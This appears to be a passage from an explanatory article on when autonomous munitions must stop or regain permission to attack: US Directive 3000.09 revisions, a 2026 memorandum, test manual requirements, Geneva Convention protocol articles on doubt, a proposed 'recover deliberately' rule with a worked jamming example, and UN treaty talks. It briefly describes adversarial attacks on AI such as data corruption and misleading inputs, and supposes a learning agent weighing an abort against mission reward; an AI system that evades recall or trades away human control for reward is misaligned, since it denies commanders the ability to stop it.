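Under the directive, a weapon doesn't have to stop just because it loses contact. Suppose a commander allows a munition to hunt for two hours inside a marked area, and its radio link fails after 20 minutes. It can keep hunting for the other 100 minutes if it otherwise works as intended. After that, it must stop because it needs an operator's input to continue and can't get it without a link. The directive therefore permits a command rule within the approved time and area but imposes a permission rule beyond them.

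Enforcing the time limit requires only a clock, but enforcing the area limit requires the weapon's position. Suppose the permitted area is a circle with a radius of 5 kilometres, and an enemy jams satellite navigation. With the sensor error used earlier for a drone flying on inertial sensors alone, the weapon's estimated position could be off by 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. To be certain of staying inside the circle, the weapon would have to keep its estimated position within 3.2 kilometres of the centre, which leaves 41 percent of the area. The directive does not specify what degree of certainty is required.

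### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already contained a duty to stop or ask, but several details were different.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the attack | Time | Time, area, and other environmental and operational constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to them | End the attack or "seek" operator input | End the attack or "obtain" operator input |
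| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon behaves this way | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle with a degraded or lost link | Must not select and attack new targets by itself | No separate rule |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters most when the communications link is jammed. Read literally, the 2012 text might have let a weapon continue after requesting operator input and receiving no reply, while the 2023 text requires it to receive that input before continuing.

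Dropping the 2012 rule on lost links changed less than it might seem, because the rule was not an outright ban. A weapon that broke it could still go ahead if three senior officials approved it before development and again before fielding. The 2023 text exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from a similar review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when its link fails has such a mode, so it would normally need approval, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. But designers no longer have a plain instruction about what must not happen when the link fails.

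The 2023 text of the directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failure. It defines minimising as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this does not mean "never engaging targets". A weapon that always aborted would therefore not satisfy the directive, even though it would never fail to abort when it should. Officials have to decide how many unintended attacks are acceptable, taking into account the value of the mission.

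Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) noted that the rewrite added ethical principles and an approval flowchart but did not forbid autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the rewrite an inadequate response to the risks and found that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. That seems right for the policy as a whole, although the new limit on area and the word "obtain" make the duty to stop stricter.

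### The order to revise it in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, the memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest version available for comparison here.

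The memorandum requires AI systems that "respect the chain of command", according to an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast as *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A weapon that ignored a genuine recall would fail that requirement. But the memorandum also calls for contract terms to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a military AI system. An enemy who could forge a recall could disable the weapon, so designers would have to keep the recall function and secure it.

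In April, the Pentagon had also revised its guidance on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a chapter on future systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. If the future systems arrive, a person who only monitors them will have to intervene to stop an attack, and this safeguard will fail if the command link is lost.

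### Testing against electronic attack

A separate Department of Defense manual, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024), covers the testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in realistic conditions. It lists "cognitive electronic attack" as an example of what testing may cover. The term usually means jamming or deception that uses AI to adapt to its target.

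The manual also requires live-fire testers, who examine how well a system survives attack, to include techniques designed to defeat AI, such as corrupting its training data or feeding it misleading inputs. They must also consider attacks on the system's sensors. Test organisations must connect the real system to simulations to explore how it fails and how it performs when degraded, since some of those states would be too dangerous to create on a live range.

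Testers also have to withhold a set of data from the developers. It should include conditions unlike those in the training data and may contain false inputs. This addresses a weakness of the shields described earlier, whose guarantees fail when the camera's error rates change. But it can only help with changes the testers thought of.

After a system enters service, testers must support ways of monitoring it. The manual's examples include automatic disengagement and a return to "safer modes" if the system performs badly. The manual does not define a safer mode, and it may be hard to find one for a munition over a city.

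The manual expressly excludes reinforcement learning until testing methods mature, so it does not cover agents that might learn to weigh an abort against mission reward. The directive still requires rigorous testing of any weapon that uses such an agent, but the manual does not provide procedures for that testing.

### "Apparent" and "doubt" in the law

The nearest thing to an abort rule in international law is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the attack would cause excessive harm to civilians.

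Two other articles apply when attackers are in doubt. Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian, and Article 52 requires them to presume that the enemy is not using a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, for military action. The United States has not joined the treaty, but according to Trumbull's article for the Lieber Institute, it considers the underlying rules on distinguishing targets and on proportionate harm binding as customary law.

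Trumbull thinks that a weapon's errors in recognising targets raise concerns under Articles 50 and 52. Read narrowly, though, the presumption in Article 52 concerns doubt about how someone is using a known civilian object. When software cannot distinguish a bus from an armoured vehicle, the doubt is about what the object is. The duty in Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify a target before attacking it may fit that problem better.

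None of the articles was written for a machine that calculates probabilities. Suppose a munition has selected a vehicle as its target and calculates a 3 percent chance that the vehicle is a school bus. During the dive, the estimate rises to 30 percent. Most people would call that doubt, but it is hardly apparent that the vehicle is a school bus.

If the attack began when the crew launched the munition, one could argue that only the duty to cancel remains, and that 30 percent is too low to trigger it. If the decision to attack this vehicle came when the munition began its dive, the earlier duties to verify the target and to resolve doubt in favour of civilians should still apply. The second reading seems more natural, because nobody had considered this vehicle before launch.

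It is also unclear to whom the fact must become apparent. Trumbull holds that the legal duties bind people, who cannot delegate them to machines. On a strict version of this view, a number in the munition's memory is not apparent to anyone, and the commander's duty is to set sensible limits in advance. The opposing argument is that a commander who relies on a machine's sensors should be responsible for what they detect. Otherwise, an army could avoid the duty to cancel an attack by cutting the link to its own weapons, or by building them without one, as the makers of the drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia did.

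There is equal disagreement about how much doubt should stop an attack. If any doubt were enough, no attack would be lawful. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only when substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. This interpretation comes close to weighing doubt against the danger to the troops. Critics can reply that a presumption is of little use if it gives way when a commander most wants to fire.

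A classifier's output alone also cannot establish how much doubt a commander should have, because the share of buses among the objects that Trumbull's imaginary aircraft attacks depends on how common buses are in the area. A commander who could reasonably have little doubt about a classification where buses are rare should have a great deal of doubt about the same classification where they are common.

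If the threshold were written as a number, lawyers could examine it before the weapon enters service and testers could check whether the weapon complies with it. But what counts as reasonable doubt depends on the circumstances, including whether there is time to look again. A figure suited to a tank battle in a desert would be too lax near a school. Engineers could partly address this by setting different thresholds for different areas, but someone would still have to justify each one.

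### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

Neither the directive nor the treaty specifies what should happen when the evidence improves again. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, addresses this problem in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He describes a munition that has rightly lost permission to attack because its link, navigation and camera have all deteriorated. Then the link returns briefly, or the camera holds a target for a few seconds. If software restores full permission as soon as one reading improves, an enemy who controls the interference can choose when the weapon may fire.

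Oktenli proposes the rule "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Under this rule, the weapon would lose permission as soon as a mandatory condition fails. It would regain permission only after valid evidence has persisted, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given new input, or some combination of these. He argues for the rule but reports no simulation or trial of it.

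The idea borrows from hysteresis, which engineers use to stop a system from switching back and forth around a single threshold. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 does not keep switching when the room is at about 20.

The trace below uses invented numbers. Each second, the munition scores its evidence out of 100, and it loses permission to attack when the score falls below 70. One rule restores permission when the score returns to 70, another when it reaches 80, and the third after five consecutive readings of at least 80.

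| Second | Score | Regain at 70 | Regain at 80 | Regain after five readings of 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 2 | 60 | No | No | No |
| 3 | 75 | Permitted | No | No |
| 4 | 65 | No | No | No |
| 5 | 82 | Permitted | Permitted | No |
| 6 | 68 | No | No | No |
| 7 | 85 | Permitted | Permitted | No |
| 8 | 86 | Permitted | Permitted | No |
| 9 | 88 | Permitted | Permitted | No |
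| 10 | 84 | Permitted | Permitted | No |
| 11 | 87 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

With a single threshold, the permission changes six times in eleven seconds. A gap between the thresholds removes the brief recovery at second 3 but not the one at second 5. If the rule also requires five good readings, the permission changes only twice, but the munition must wait four extra seconds after second 7. A missile flying at 250 metres a second would cover a kilometre in that time.

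A weighing agent could reach a similar result without a special rule, provided it kept a record of the interference. Suppose a jammed munition gets a clean reading in 20 percent of seconds, and an unjammed one in 95 percent. If the munition initially estimates a 5 percent chance that it is being jammed, one clean reading reduces this to about 1 percent. But if it has just lost its signals and puts the chance at 90 percent, one clean reading reduces it only to 65 percent. If the readings are independent, it takes four in a row to bring the chance below 2 percent. A clean reading leaves more doubt after an attack than before one, which is a good reason for making recovery slower than loss.

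Persistence alone does not help against an enemy who can send steady false signals. The drone in the New Mexico test received false satellite signals that agreed with one another, and waiting would not have exposed them. Oktenli's list would allow designers to rely on persistence alone, but for a weapon that may face spoofing, they would do better to require independent confirmation or an operator.

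He proposes three further steps. First, before a weapon is fielded, its designers should list the evidence it needs for each kind of action, so that lawyers can review the list. The weapon might need only its position to be permitted to navigate, but to be permitted to attack it might also need a confirmed target, a current map of protected sites and an available operator.

The weapon should also link each permission to attack to the evidence used to grant it. If the camera's tracking jumps from a tank to the truck beside it, the permission to attack the tank should lapse. At Kunduz, the crew used a clearance meant for one compound to attack another.

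Finally, testers should attack the recovery process and plot the weapon's permissions throughout. They would check whether it loses permission at the right point, whether it regains permission too early, and whether short bursts of jamming can make it repeatedly lose and regain permission. Oktenli argues that US policy already requires most of what such a test needs, but not a record of how permissions change over time. He somewhat overstates the manual's requirements, because the manual gives cognitive electronic attack as an example and does not require it in every test. He is right about the gap, however, because a classifier's accuracy does not show when the weapon was permitted to fire.

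### Could an enemy jam its way to safety?

One objection is that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously, so that no weapon ever has permission to attack. Oktenli replies that the enemy will attack sensors and communications anyway, and that leaving a weapon's permissions unchanged "simply converts uncertainty into permission."

He would also have the weapon lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. A munition that may not attack could still navigate, watch a target, move, relay data or return to a set area. It might keep permission to attack certain kinds of target if several independent sensors on board still agreed. The enemy would then have to defeat all those sensors, and the munition would be ready to act if the jamming stopped.

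This reply reduces the military disadvantage caused by jamming but does not remove it. A munition that can only watch a tank column does not stop it, and the munition will eventually run out of fuel. The enemy still gets the protection it wanted, at least for as long as it can keep jamming.

A slow recovery also makes that protection easier for an enemy to get. Under the rule in the trace, the munition needs five good seconds in a row, so an enemy can keep it from regaining permission by jamming one second in every five. With a single threshold, the same jamming would block attacks only 20 percent of the time. If the rule required 30 good seconds, jamming one second in every 30 would be enough. Oktenli notes that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. He gives this as a reason not to restore permission too quickly, but it is also a reason not to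 wait too long.

He does not propose one recovery time for every weapon, because a short-range system that defends a base against a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition that loiters near civilians. A few seconds without permission to fire could be fatal for the base, but the munition would usually just miss one opportunity to strike.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that most others support.

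Whether a weapon can be stopped has been part of the debate over which weapons the rules should cover. In 2018 China proposed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon, including that nobody could terminate it once it had started. Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that the Chinese criteria cover only weapons that would presumably be illegal anyway. A munition with a recall function would not meet the criteria, even if an enemy could easily jam the recall.

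Cherry and Johnson, two military lawyers at the US Naval War College, think that existing law and responsible national policy already provide enough control. Cherry had served on the US delegation to the talks, and their conclusion matches the American position. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding limits on the duration, area and scale of autonomous weapons use. The Pentagon's directive also requires limits on time and area, but lets commanders set them.

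States agree more readily on the general principle of human control than on what it requires. In 2019 they endorsed the principle that people must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Some states also want a person to be able to intervene when a weapon's own safeguards fail. That person may be unable to intervene if the communications link is jammed, so a requirement for human control would need to include limits that the weapon can enforce on its own.

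Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reported that a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument by the time of the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The experts had not decided whether it should be legally binding. Anews does not give the agreed wording on deactivation, limits or human control, so its report does not show whether the elements would require a weapon to stop when it loses contact.

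The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the path to one was "still open", according to Anews. The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to begin negotiating binding rules at once.

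Support for such rules was broad. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, and according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, more than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference. Major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate. Stop Killer Robots has suggested moving the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no single country could block them, but a treaty made there would bind only the states that joined it.
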